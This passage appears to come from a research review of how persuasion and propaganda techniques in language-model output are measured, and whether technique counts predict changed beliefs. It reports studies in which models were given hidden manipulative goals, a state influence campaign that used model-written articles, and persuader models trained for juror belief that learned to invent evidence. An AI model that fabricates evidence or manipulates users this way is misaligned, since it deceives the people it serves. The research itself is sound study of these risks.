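Jose and colleagues then tried to stop the models from writing propaganda. Instructing GPT-4o to be factual and refuse propaganda had almost no effect, since the article-level detector still classed 99% of its articles as propaganda. Further training worked much better. They built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral, and trained Llama in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined the two methods in one step.

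They gave each version the original propaganda prompt with 250 new theses.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Techniques per article | Share classed as propaganda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24.1 | 77% |
| SFT | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

Fine-tuning with ORPO removed 93% of the techniques. When asked for propaganda, the fine-tuned model wrote articles with fewer labels than the original model's neutral articles, which averaged 2.6. Two of the experts read 50 of the fine-tuned model's articles without knowing the detector's verdict. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were.

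The two detectors rank the other two methods differently. DPO left slightly fewer techniques per article than SFT, which puts it second of the three methods, but the article-level detector still classified twice the share of its articles as propaganda, which puts it last.

The study did not test the articles on readers, so neither measure shows that they became less persuasive. The team had trained Llama to imitate articles without loaded language, so successful training should lower its count. An article without loaded language can still persuade readers, as the unlabelled sentence about the Mill Lane clinic's 4,100 patients might.

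Even if the tuned model's articles persuaded fewer people, the missing techniques might not be the reason. The neutral articles used for training also presented several viewpoints evenly, so the model may have learned to include counterarguments, which could reduce persuasion without any change in emotive wording.

### Five chatbots rewriting the same articles

Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, had a person label the text instead of using detectors. They selected 19 propaganda articles that promoted one side but made largely true central claims. All appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote them. Five chatbots then rewrote each article: ChatGPT and Grok from the United States, DeepSeek from China, Le Chat from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. The prompt asked them to keep the original's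 topic, bias and style but make the tone stronger and more persuasive.

On average, all five chatbots used more techniques than the original writers, but from a narrower range. Loaded language, mostly negative, was the most common technique. Appeals to authority and to fear also increased, while name-calling became less common. The increases were largest in Grok and DeepSeek and smallest in Le Chat and Falcon.

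Length probably doesn't explain the general increase, since the human originals average 465 words and the chatbots' versions about 442, going by the totals in the paper. The annotator left out anything inside a direct quotation, so an insult that an article only quotes would not be counted.

Two studies with different methods found that models tend to add loaded language and appeals to fear, and often replace some of the name-calling. This agreement makes it less likely that either result comes only from how one team labelled its texts. Only the hand-labelled study found an increase in appeals to authority, because the detector that Jose and colleagues used doesn't detect that technique.

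Giving every chatbot the same 19 originals is a good way to compare them. The ranking is provisional, though, because the results are preliminary, only one annotator had labelled the texts, and the paper gives no counts for individual chatbots. The ranking also describes how each chatbot responded to a request for a stronger tone, so one that added few techniques might have ignored part of the request or tried to persuade in some other way.

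Alvestad and colleagues left the effect on readers for later research. Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes some early results from the follow-up project. The models' appeals to authority were often generic, with phrases such as "experts believe", and their articles often ended with appeals to values such as fairness. American readers who didn't know the source rated AI-generated disinformation as more credible and more informative than disinformation written by people, but did not rate it highly for emotional appeal.

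The last result is surprising if AI-generated propaganda contains more loaded language and more appeals to fear. Jære gives no figures and doesn't say whether the readers saw any of the 114 texts from the earlier study, so the two results may concern different material. But they suggest that evaluators should not assume readers will find a text emotional because it has many labels for emotional techniques. Credibility ratings also don't measure whether readers changed their beliefs.

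### When the prompt names the technique

The largest of these datasets contains 134,136 messages. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from ten American agencies, most of them concerned with defence. For each release, each model wrote one message for every technique in the 23-technique list, first as a press statement and then as a social-media post:

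3 models × 23 techniques × 972 releases × 2 formats = 134,136 messages

The dataset's design gives each model exactly 1,944 messages for each technique, so counting the assigned labels would show that all three models used straw men and loaded language equally often. The labels also record only the requested technique. A message written in response to a request for a slogan may also contain plenty of loaded language, and the team doesn't mention, in describing how it built the dataset, any check that each message contains the requested technique.

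Kao and colleagues instead compared the models by counting words that a dictionary associates with five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care words made up 42% of the moral words in Gemma's messages, 32% in GPT-4's and 31% in Llama's. Llama used loyalty words about as often as care words.

These percentages describe the mix of moral words, not their number, so a message with two such words could have the same profile as one with fifty. The subject matter may also affect them, since defence agencies write a lot about protection and command. All three models responded to the same releases, so the differences between them are still informative about vocabulary, but those differences don't show which model chose better arguments or persuaded more readers.

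The dataset could be more useful for testing detectors. It has 5,832 messages meant to contain a straw man, while the 2019 corpus has 15 examples. If people labelled a sample, researchers could measure how often each model produced the technique it was asked for, and how often a detector then found it. They could not easily add newer models under the same conditions because the team withheld the exact prompt to prevent misuse.

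### Models as readers of propaganda

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) examined how models react to propaganda techniques in human-written text. They used 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from English news. Half of each set contained loaded language, name-calling, a slogan or an appeal to fear, and the other half contained no technique.

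Six small open models rated how likely they would be to endorse each text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The team prompted the models to answer as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social-media user. The table gives average ratings estimated with a regression.

| Persona | Tweets without technique | Tweets with technique | News without technique | News with technique |
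| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

When prompted to act as a typical user, the models rated tweets with a propaganda technique 0.81 points lower than tweets without one. For news passages, the difference was only 0.13 points. When the models were given a right-leaning persona, the difference disappeared for tweets and reversed for news. The same four labels were therefore associated with quite different ratings depending on the source of the text and one phrase in the prompt.

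The techniques may not have caused these differences. Tweets that use name-calling also attack particular people, and a model may rate them low because of the target or the political position. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing two versions of each message that make the same claim, one with the technique and one without.

The ratings are also a poor basis for ranking the models. For tweets without a technique, the typical-user averages ranged from 2.52 for Mistral to 3.23 for Phi, a Microsoft model. That gap is nearly as large as the difference associated with techniques, and it may only show that some models tend to choose higher numbers. The regression gives each model its own baseline but estimates a single effect of techniques for all six, so it can't show which model's ratings changed most. Antelmi and colleagues say they measured stated endorsement, not whether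 a message changed a model's later answers or the model could persuade anyone else.

### Propaganda outside the laboratory

In laboratory studies, the researchers write the prompt. In real campaigns, the prompt is usually secret, so an observer may mistake the operator's choices for the model's tendencies. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence campaign that published through a network of imitation news sites. Unusually, remnants of the model's instructions had survived on 50 of the 84 sites.

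One published article included the model's report on how it had followed a ten-point checklist. The operator had told it to rewrite an existing article in French, remove references to other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents and write positively about Vladimir Putin.

Icard and colleagues compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 from a mainstream French press group. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average campaign article and 32% of the average mainstream one. The campaign's articles were also vaguer, more subjective and more negative. The low share of quotations could come from the checklist's instruction to remove other media rather than from a tendency of the model to avoid quoting sources. The full checklist appears in only one article, so it isn't certain that the model was given it for the others. However, the model left comments about its task in 115 articles,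 which the researchers take as evidence of a standard set of instructions.

Their tests suggest that models from the Llama 3 family probably wrote the articles, and that Mistral's models may also have been used. It would be wrong to treat the articles' negativity as a property of Llama. A researcher could measure how much the model contributed by giving several models the same checklist and source articles and comparing the results.

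Moltbook is a Reddit-style site for AI agents, and the instructions those agents were given remain unknown. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 673,127 posts. The model labelled 6.3% of all posts and 42% of political posts as propaganda. On a sample of posts, its propaganda labels agreed with those of two experts (kappa of 0.64 and 0.67) about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

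The 42% and the 99% for GPT-4o in the laboratory measure different behaviour. People register and prompt the agents on Moltbook, and some may pose as agents themselves. Ten accounts produced 24% of the political propaganda, so a few owners who had set their agents to campaign could account for much of it. The study doesn't break the posts down by the language model that wrote them.

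## Which of the models' persuasive methods do the taxonomies miss?

The propaganda taxonomies come from news, memes and political speech, but people often ask language models for advice or explanations. If models influence people in those conversations by methods the taxonomies don't include, even perfectly reliable labeling won't detect those methods.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Washington studied everyday conversations in which the user wants information or advice. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, which cover marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in a conversation with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek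 V3 or Qwen3. The simulated user followed one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Each combination ran twice, once with minimal instructions for the answering model and once with instructions to be persuasive:

40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 sets of instructions = 6,000 conversations

The list of 40 techniques comes from a 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues of how to persuade models to break their safety rules. It includes logical appeals, evidence, encouragement and threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled up to three techniques in each reply. It also labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments people wrote under the same posts.

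| | Models | Reddit commenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one technique | 99.96% (7,654 of 7,657 replies) | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing (stressing the good or bad side of something) | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Different techniques used | 35 | 27 |

People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did, by 10.3 percentage points, and used personal testimony more often, by 7.8 points.

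The models used a different mix of techniques for each subject. Logical appeals appeared in 76% to 82% of replies about politics, marketing and general explanations. The rate for mental health would be only about 40%, assuming the four forums supplied equal numbers of replies. Encouragement rose most there, to 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. The researchers consider this shift arguably appropriate, but warn that so much affirmation could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help.

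The 99.96% figure depends heavily on how broadly the list defines persuasion. The labelling prompt illustrated logical appeal with an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. Under that definition, a model that accurately answers a smoker's question has used a persuasive technique. All three worked examples in the prompt also contained techniques, which may have biased Gemini toward finding them in every message. The researchers caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message is persuasive.

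Labelling errors could also account for part of the gap between models and people. To test Gemini's labels, two experts labelled small samples of the model replies and Reddit comments. On the usual reading of the accuracy figures, Gemini got at least one label right in 98% of the model replies but in only 73% of the Reddit comments. Gemini was also one of the five models whose replies it labelled. Even so, only very large errors could reverse the difference in logical appeals, which were three times as common in the models' replies as in the comments.

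### Why a yes-or-no score stops working

Scoring each reply by whether it contained a technique would barely distinguish the five models, because only three of the 7,657 replies contained none. If each model wrote about 1,530 replies, a model that wrote all three would still score 99.8%, and the other four would score 100%. The score would miss that Claude Sonnet 4 used logic and evidence more than average, while Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion.

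Length makes the problem worse. Suppose each sentence has the same chance *q* of containing a technique, independently of the others. For a reply with *n* sentences:

chance of at least one technique = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each sentence independently has a 20% chance of containing a technique, a three-sentence comment has a 49% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence answer has a 99% chance. Doubling the rate to 40% would raise the comment's chance to 78% but the answer's by only about one point. Chatbots tend to write long answers, so a yes-or-no score is least sensitive to differences in technique use in the texts that evaluators most want to compare.

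When the models were instructed to be persuasive, the share of logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Reflective thinking, which includes asking people about their own reasons, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. The models had therefore become more assertive and asked fewer questions, but a yes-or-no score could not have shown this change because it already stood at 99.96%.

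Counting techniques instead would help somewhat, but the three-label limit also caps the count, so a reply with six techniques gets the same count as one with three. Comparing how often each technique occurs, as the researchers did, keeps more information.

The same difficulty arises in conversations between people. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, labelled 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 72% of the conversations and rational appeals in 56%. Because these appeals are so common, the researchers call a strategy's presence or absence "a coarse signal".

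### What the 23 techniques leave out

The six most common techniques in the audit were logical appeal, framing, reflective thinking, encouragement, evidence and appeals to positive emotion. Only the last roughly matches any of the 23 propaganda techniques, namely loaded language and appeals to values. The two extra techniques in *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* don't cover the other five. The 23 include several kinds of bad reasoning but no label for good reasoning. Piskorski and colleagues had annotators label framing in a separate task, recording whether an article treated its subject as a matter of economics, morality, security and so on.

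Models also rely on these missing methods when persuasion is their task. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) classified messages from models trying to change another party's beliefs, using eight strategies that included evidence, politeness and reciprocity. The main strategies were usually evidence, credibility and impact. Of these three, an evaluator using the 23 techniques would find at most some of the appeals to credibility, which they would label as appeal to authority.

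Guo and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the 23 techniques with another list, their own 48 strategies from fact-checked claims. Of the 20 techniques with a counterpart in that list, 13 match directly and seven only partly. Loaded language, for example, only partly matches their "emotional appeal", which covers emotive scenarios as well as wording.

Appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and conversation killer have no counterpart. All three are ways to answer an opponent or escape a discussion, so they would be less likely to appear in a collection of single claims.

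In the other direction the match is much poorer. The comparison pairs the 23 techniques with only 23 of the 48 strategies and leaves 25 unmatched. Going by the prevalence figures, those 25 account for about 38% of all the strategy labels in the fact-checked claims. Many of them degrade or imitate evidence:

- false attribution, which credits a false claim to a reputable source (23.7% of claims)
- cherry-picking, which selects favourable data and ignores the rest (20.4%)
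- missing context (11.4%)
- unverified claims (11.3%)
- anecdotes in place of stronger evidence (10.6%)
- misleading statistics (3.4%)

These omissions follow from the propaganda annotators' instructions, which were not to confuse labelling with fact-checking and not to use outside knowledge. Some annotators, especially those with fact-checking experience, wanted to label a passage as simplification because it left out relevant information. Piskorski and colleagues treated this as a mistake, since the label was for particular patterns of argument. These instructions make the labels easier to apply consistently, but they also mean an invented statistic in a calm sentence gets no label.

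The list of 48 also has gaps. Guo and colleagues found no reciprocity, which means doing someone a favour so that they will return it. They suggest that this is because reciprocity develops over an exchange and their data consists of isolated claims. A chatbot can converse over many turns, so its evaluators can't assume that reciprocity is rare.

Persuasion researchers have studied such exchanges for decades. Petrova and colleagues based their list of 41 strategies on Robert Cialdini's 1984 principles of influence and on the 16 ways of gaining compliance that Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt described in 1967. The table compares their list with the other two.

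| Method | 23 techniques (news) | 48 strategies (fact-checked claims) | 41 strategies (donation conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound evidence or reasoning | none | none | Rational appeal; logical appeal |
| Invented or misattributed evidence | none | Fabrication; false attribution | none |
| Returning favours | none | none | Reciprocity |
| Rapport | none | none | Greeting / rapport, counted as conversation management |
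| Fear | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear | Fear appeal |
| Insults | Name-calling | Character assassination (partial match) | none |

Greetings and rapport made up 10.0% of the persuaders' turns in the donation conversations. Petrova and colleagues didn't count them as persuasion, although friendliness may well affect whether someone agrees to donate. Rational appeal, the most common strategy they did count, made up 8.8%. One language model gave each turn a single label. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of two other models, so the percentages are approximate.

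None of the three lists covers everything in the table, and each reflects the texts its makers worked from. Combining them would improve coverage, but the combined list would still need a way to distinguish ordinary explanations from attempts to persuade. Otherwise, nearly every reply would again count as containing a technique.

### Two answers about a blood-pressure tablet

An invented example shows how the gap affects a score. Someone asks a chatbot whether to start taking a tablet that their doctor has offered for high blood pressure. One model gives a calm reply:

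> In a trial of 8,000 people with readings like yours, 40 in every 1,000 who took the tablet had a stroke or heart attack within five years, compared with 60 in every 1,000 who took a placebo. About 50 in every 1,000 developed a dry cough, which stopped when they changed tablets. For you, the likely benefit is larger than the likely harm. You could start on the lowest dose and check your pressure again in four weeks.

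Another model gives an alarmed one:

> High blood pressure is a silent killer. Everyone your age takes these tablets, so you should too. Either you start tonight or you gamble with your life. Do you want your children to find you on the kitchen floor? Now is the time to act.

The guidelines for the 23 techniques lead to these labels:

| Passage | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Calm reply, all four sentences | none |
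| "silent killer" | Loaded language |
| "Everyone your age takes these tablets, so you should too." | Appeal to popularity |
| "Either you start tonight or you gamble with your life." | False dilemma; appeal to fear |
| "Do you want your children to find you on the kitchen floor?" | Appeal to fear |
| "Now is the time to act." | Appeal to time |

The alarmed reply has six labels in five sentences, and the calm one has none. The calm reply mentions a trial but only reports the numbers, and the guidelines distinguish citing a source from relying on its prestige. If a careless annotator marked the trial as an appeal to authority, the calm reply would have one label in four sentences, still far below the alarmed reply's rate.

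The calm reply is still an attempt to persuade. It recommends the tablet, puts the benefit before the side effect and ends with an easy first step. A hesitant patient might accept the tablet because of those figures and might distrust a chatbot that mentioned their children finding them dead. If the calm reply convinced 30 patients in 100 and the alarmed one convinced ten, the calm reply would still score zero and the alarmed one six, and the scores would be the same if those results were reversed.

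On Zeng and colleagues' list, the calm reply would count as using evidence and a logical appeal. The alarmed reply would count as using social proof (pointing to what most people do), negative emotion and time pressure. Both replies would get the same yes-or-no score because each contains at least one technique.

### Could the score measure manipulation instead?

Someone who uses the 23 techniques could answer that the calm reply should score zero. An evaluator may care only about manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues call the use of accurate evidence and sound reasoning rational persuasion. A list of suspect techniques suits that evaluator better than one that counts every explanation, because it would flag the remark about the kitchen floor without penalising a model for giving a patient good reasons to take a tablet.

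This defence works best for techniques that are faulty by definition, such as the straw man and the red herring. Either one is rarely justified when someone asks a model for advice, so a model that often used either would be worth examining even if it persuaded nobody.

The defence is weaker for techniques that people can use fairly, for example by citing a genuine expert. The guidelines illustrate appeal to time with Martin Luther King's 1963 declaration that "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy". If the patient had chest pain and a dangerously high reading, a responsible chatbot would tell them to call an ambulance at once because waiting could kill them. An annotator could label that advice as appeals to fear and time. Treating either label as evidence of manipulation would reward a model for being less clear in an emergency.

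Even a technique that is faulty by definition can be hard to identify without outside knowledge. One of the guidelines' examples of a false dilemma or no choice is "There is no alternative to Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine." Whether this is manipulative depends on which vaccines were available to the listener, but under the guidelines, annotators were not supposed to use outside knowledge.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues show that treating persuasion techniques as signs of dishonesty can lead a language model to doubt true claims. They asked models to rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7. After Gemini 2.5 Flash read a description of common persuasion strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. When the description also explained that a strategy is about how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true, belief in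 true claims rose and belief in false ones fell. Without that explanation, GPT-4o-mini did not become more suspicious of true claims, and the researchers detected no such effect in people, so the risk depends on who is using the labels.

The list's most serious weakness is that it omits some of the clearest forms of manipulation, such as inventing evidence. If the model invented the trial of 8,000 people, the calm reply is deceptive but still scores zero. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found that training a model to persuade can lead it to invent evidence. They had two small Qwen models play the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court, and rewarded them mainly for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

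When the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, the models initially invented about one piece of evidence per game, but after 100 training steps they invented more than six. None of the 23 technique labels covers invented evidence, so counting techniques could miss this increase entirely. Wei and colleagues could identify the inventions because each case came with a fixed set of evidence. An ordinary health question has no such set, so an evaluator would have to check the models' claims against medical sources.

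Wei and colleagues adapted Zeng and colleagues' list into 42 strategies and divided them into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. The unacceptable group contains distortions, such as false information, and coercion, such as threats. Appeals to fear, time pressure and citing authorities are all in the acceptable group. This gives quite different results for the blood-pressure example:

| Reply | Labels from the 23 techniques | Unacceptable strategies among the 42 |
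| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, with real figures | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, with invented figures | 0 | 1 (false information) |
| Alarmed | 6 | 0, or 1 if the warning counts as a threat |

The last row is uncertain because the definitions overlap. Negative emotion appeal and threats both include using negative consequences to influence someone, but only the first is classed as acceptable. An annotator therefore has to make the moral judgement that the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

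A score that counts only clearly unethical strategies can also stay near zero. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used Zeng and colleagues' list to label sentences from three persuasion scenarios, then divided the strategies into ethical and unethical. Only 40 of about 10,600 sentences contained an unethical strategy, and all 40 came from the same scenario. Scarcity, which made up 15% of the sentences in a scenario about a hotel, counted as ethical. Telling a customer that only one room is left is useful if it's true and manipulative if it isn't, so the low total partly reflects the decision to count scarcity as ethical.

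Of the 23 techniques, an evaluator could count only those in the distraction and simplification families, which are mostly faulty arguments. That score would be easier to defend as a measure of manipulation, but annotators and detectors have the most trouble with these two families. Counting the techniques that detectors find most easily would instead flag a chatbot for calling a dangerous illness "deadly" and miss one that calmly invented a clinical trial.

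## Do messages with more techniques change more minds?

A list that misses many of the models' methods could still measure persuasiveness if texts with more of the listed techniques also changed more minds. To test this, researchers have to count the techniques in a model's text and separately measure what people believe or do afterwards. Four research teams have run similar experiments with language models. They did not use the 23 propaganda techniques, but some of the methods they studied closely resemble them.

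### Tripling the number of manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered whether to support a policy such as live facial recognition, how to split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to prefer. They rated their initial view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with the model for at least five turns while it followed hidden instructions to push them towards one option.

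The chats came in two versions. In the explicit version, the model's prompt included a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit version, the prompt included the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and it included instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The team looked for eight cues. The last column of the table gives the closest propaganda technique, going by the definitions.

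| Cue | What the model does | Closest technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | Appeal to fear or prejudice |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the user feel that they have acted wrongly or would harm others | Appeal to pity (25-technique list only) |
| Othering and maligning | Gives an out-group bad qualities or unfair blame | Name-calling; questioning the reputation |
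| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions that inform the user | Casting doubt |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Makes the user question their own memory or judgement | none |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the user to follow a group's norms | Appeal to popularity |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses the user to act by stressing limited time or supply | Appeal to time |
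| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to materialise | none |

A language model acting as judge checked every reply in the public-policy chats and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the explicit version and 8.8% in the non-explicit version. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

The next table shows what participants in the public-policy studies did, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. Strengthening a view meant moving at least halfway to the end of the scale, and was possible only for people who started out neutral or on the model's side. Only people who started out opposed could switch sides.

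| | Cards | Non-explicit chat | Explicit chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with a cue | not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The explicit prompt more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chats. Beliefs differed clearly between people who talked to the model and people who read the cards, and most of that difference appeared even when the model used few cues. An evaluator who ranked the two versions by cue count would have expected a much larger gap in their effects.

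The cues may still have an effect. Among people who started out opposed, the 95% interval for the difference between the chats runs from about 3 points in favour of the non-explicit version to 9 points in favour of the explicit one. The two groups also differed less in what they saw than the headline percentages suggest. If the cues were spread evenly and independently over five replies, about 84% of the explicit chats and 37% of the non-explicit chats would contain at least one. If seeing a cue raised a person's chance of switching sides by 10 points, the two versions would then differ by less than 5 points, which the study could easily have missed.

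The comparison also tests the prompts. A model told to use guilt and fear may devote less of each reply to evidence, so a cue could persuade people even if the prompt that produced it didn't make the replies more persuasive overall.

### Finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two chats on twelve outcomes across three domains and found a significant difference on three of them. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their view after the explicit chat and 42% after the non-explicit one. In health, the explicit chat strengthened people's preferences more often (59% against 50%) and switched them more often (55% against 41%).

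The 14-point gap in switching is the best evidence in the study that the explicit prompt helped the model persuade. But the team counted cues only in public policy, where it had checked its judge, so how much the cues differed in health is unknown. Participants also rated the explicit health chatbot as more knowledgeable than the non-explicit one (3.32 against 2.78 out of 5) and more helpful. The prompt may have worked partly by making the chatbot less stiff and more pleasant to talk to.

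The chats' effect relative to the cards also varied by domain. Measured by odds ratios, it was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the non-explicit chat strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. This was partly because the cards were more persuasive in some domains than in others. They strengthened the views of 58% of people in health, where they looked like reviews from a focus group, but only 17% in finance. The explicit chat therefore had an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening views in finance and 1.04 in health, although a larger share of people strengthened their views after the health chat. Testing a technique score against such effects would require control material that is equally persuasive in each domain.

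Beliefs and actions did not always change together. In public policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often than British and American participants but were more willing to commit themselves or give up money. A score that predicts changes in belief may therefore not predict action, or vice versa.

### Cues that went with more or less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues in public-policy chats were associated with particular outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model promoted when their chats contained appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when the chats contained othering or attempts to make them doubt their sources of information.

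If these associations reflected real effects, appeals to fear would hinder persuasion and insults would help it, so a simple total of the two would be a poor score. Jose and colleagues' detector found four times as many appeals to fear in GPT-4o's articles as in human propaganda, which would then be a reason to expect GPT-4o's articles to persuade less.

However, the correlations are exploratory. With eight cues and four outcomes, there were up to 32 correlations to test, and the team did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 32 would appear significant by chance. The team also revised these results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

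Nor do the correlations show what caused what, because the model chose when to use each cue and may have chosen differently with different people. Suppose half the participants are open to persuasion and half are resistant. Appeals to fear have no effect on anyone, but the model makes them in 10% of its chats with open people and 30% of its chats with resistant ones, because it tries harder when it meets resistance. Suppose also that 60% of the open people switch sides and 20% of the resistant ones do:

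- chats with an appeal to fear: 25% open people, so 30% switch
- chats without one: 56% open people, so 42.5% switch

The appeals to fear seem to lower the model's result by 12.5 points, even though they have no effect. Casting doubt could seem to raise the result, also without having any effect, if the model criticised the police or the press mainly to people who had already said they distrusted them.

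The other party's behaviour may affect how often the model uses cues. When language models played the participants in the study, the share of replies with a cue rose to 64.5% in the explicit version and 22.3% in the non-explicit one. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants respond differently from real ones.

Mistakes by the judge add to the uncertainty. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a difficult set, and its agreement with experts on a small sample of the difficult replies was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15). Random mistakes would make a real association look weaker than it is, but they cannot explain why the two chats had such similar outcomes, because that comparison uses only what participants said and did.

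### Information against psychological strategies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested persuasion strategies on a much larger scale. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

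The team gave the model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to use facts and evidence, storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values), or deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning method that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

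Moral reframing closely resembles appeal to values, one of the 23 propaganda techniques, but the list has no label for facts and evidence. An evaluator who counted techniques would therefore probably have scored the moral-reframing conversations higher than the information-heavy ones, even though the information-heavy ones were more persuasive in this experiment. Appeals to values may not put people off, though. They may just have left the model less room for facts.

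To see whether facts explained the results, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts.

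The correlation between a prompt's number of claims and its persuasive effect was 0.77 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues had reported 0.76 in the preprint, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Both intervals range from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one, probably mainly because there were only eight prompts. An ordinary interval for a correlation of 0.77 among eight points would run from about 0.14 to 0.96, however many people took part.

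The number of claims also can't fully explain why the models were persuasive. In one experiment, open models drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better claims or something else in the chosen replies. Propaganda techniques could be part of it, but the team didn't count them.

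With the information prompt, that same version of GPT-4o persuaded people even though 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with another prompt. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have been what persuaded them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was not significantly more persuasive. After allowing for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that conversations with more false claims changed more minds.

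A calm conversation full of claims, some of them false, can therefore be among the most persuasive and still receive hardly any technique labels.

### What persuaded voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had language models argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 then rated how far each conversation used 27 strategies, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT and DeepSeek models had also done some of the persuading, so the raters were not fully independent. Several of the strategies resemble propaganda techniques:

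- negative name-calling
- negative associations, which link the opponent to something unpopular
- social influence, which points to how many people agree
- stimulating anger

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were less persuasive, and the models used them less.

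The comparison is limited because the models seldom used these strategies. The standard prompt in the American and Canadian experiments instructed the model to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A model following that prompt has little reason to insult anyone or stir up anger, so few conversations would provide evidence on whether insults work. The ratings also have the same weakness as the correlations in the Google DeepMind study, because the models could choose different strategies for voters who were already easier or harder to persuade.

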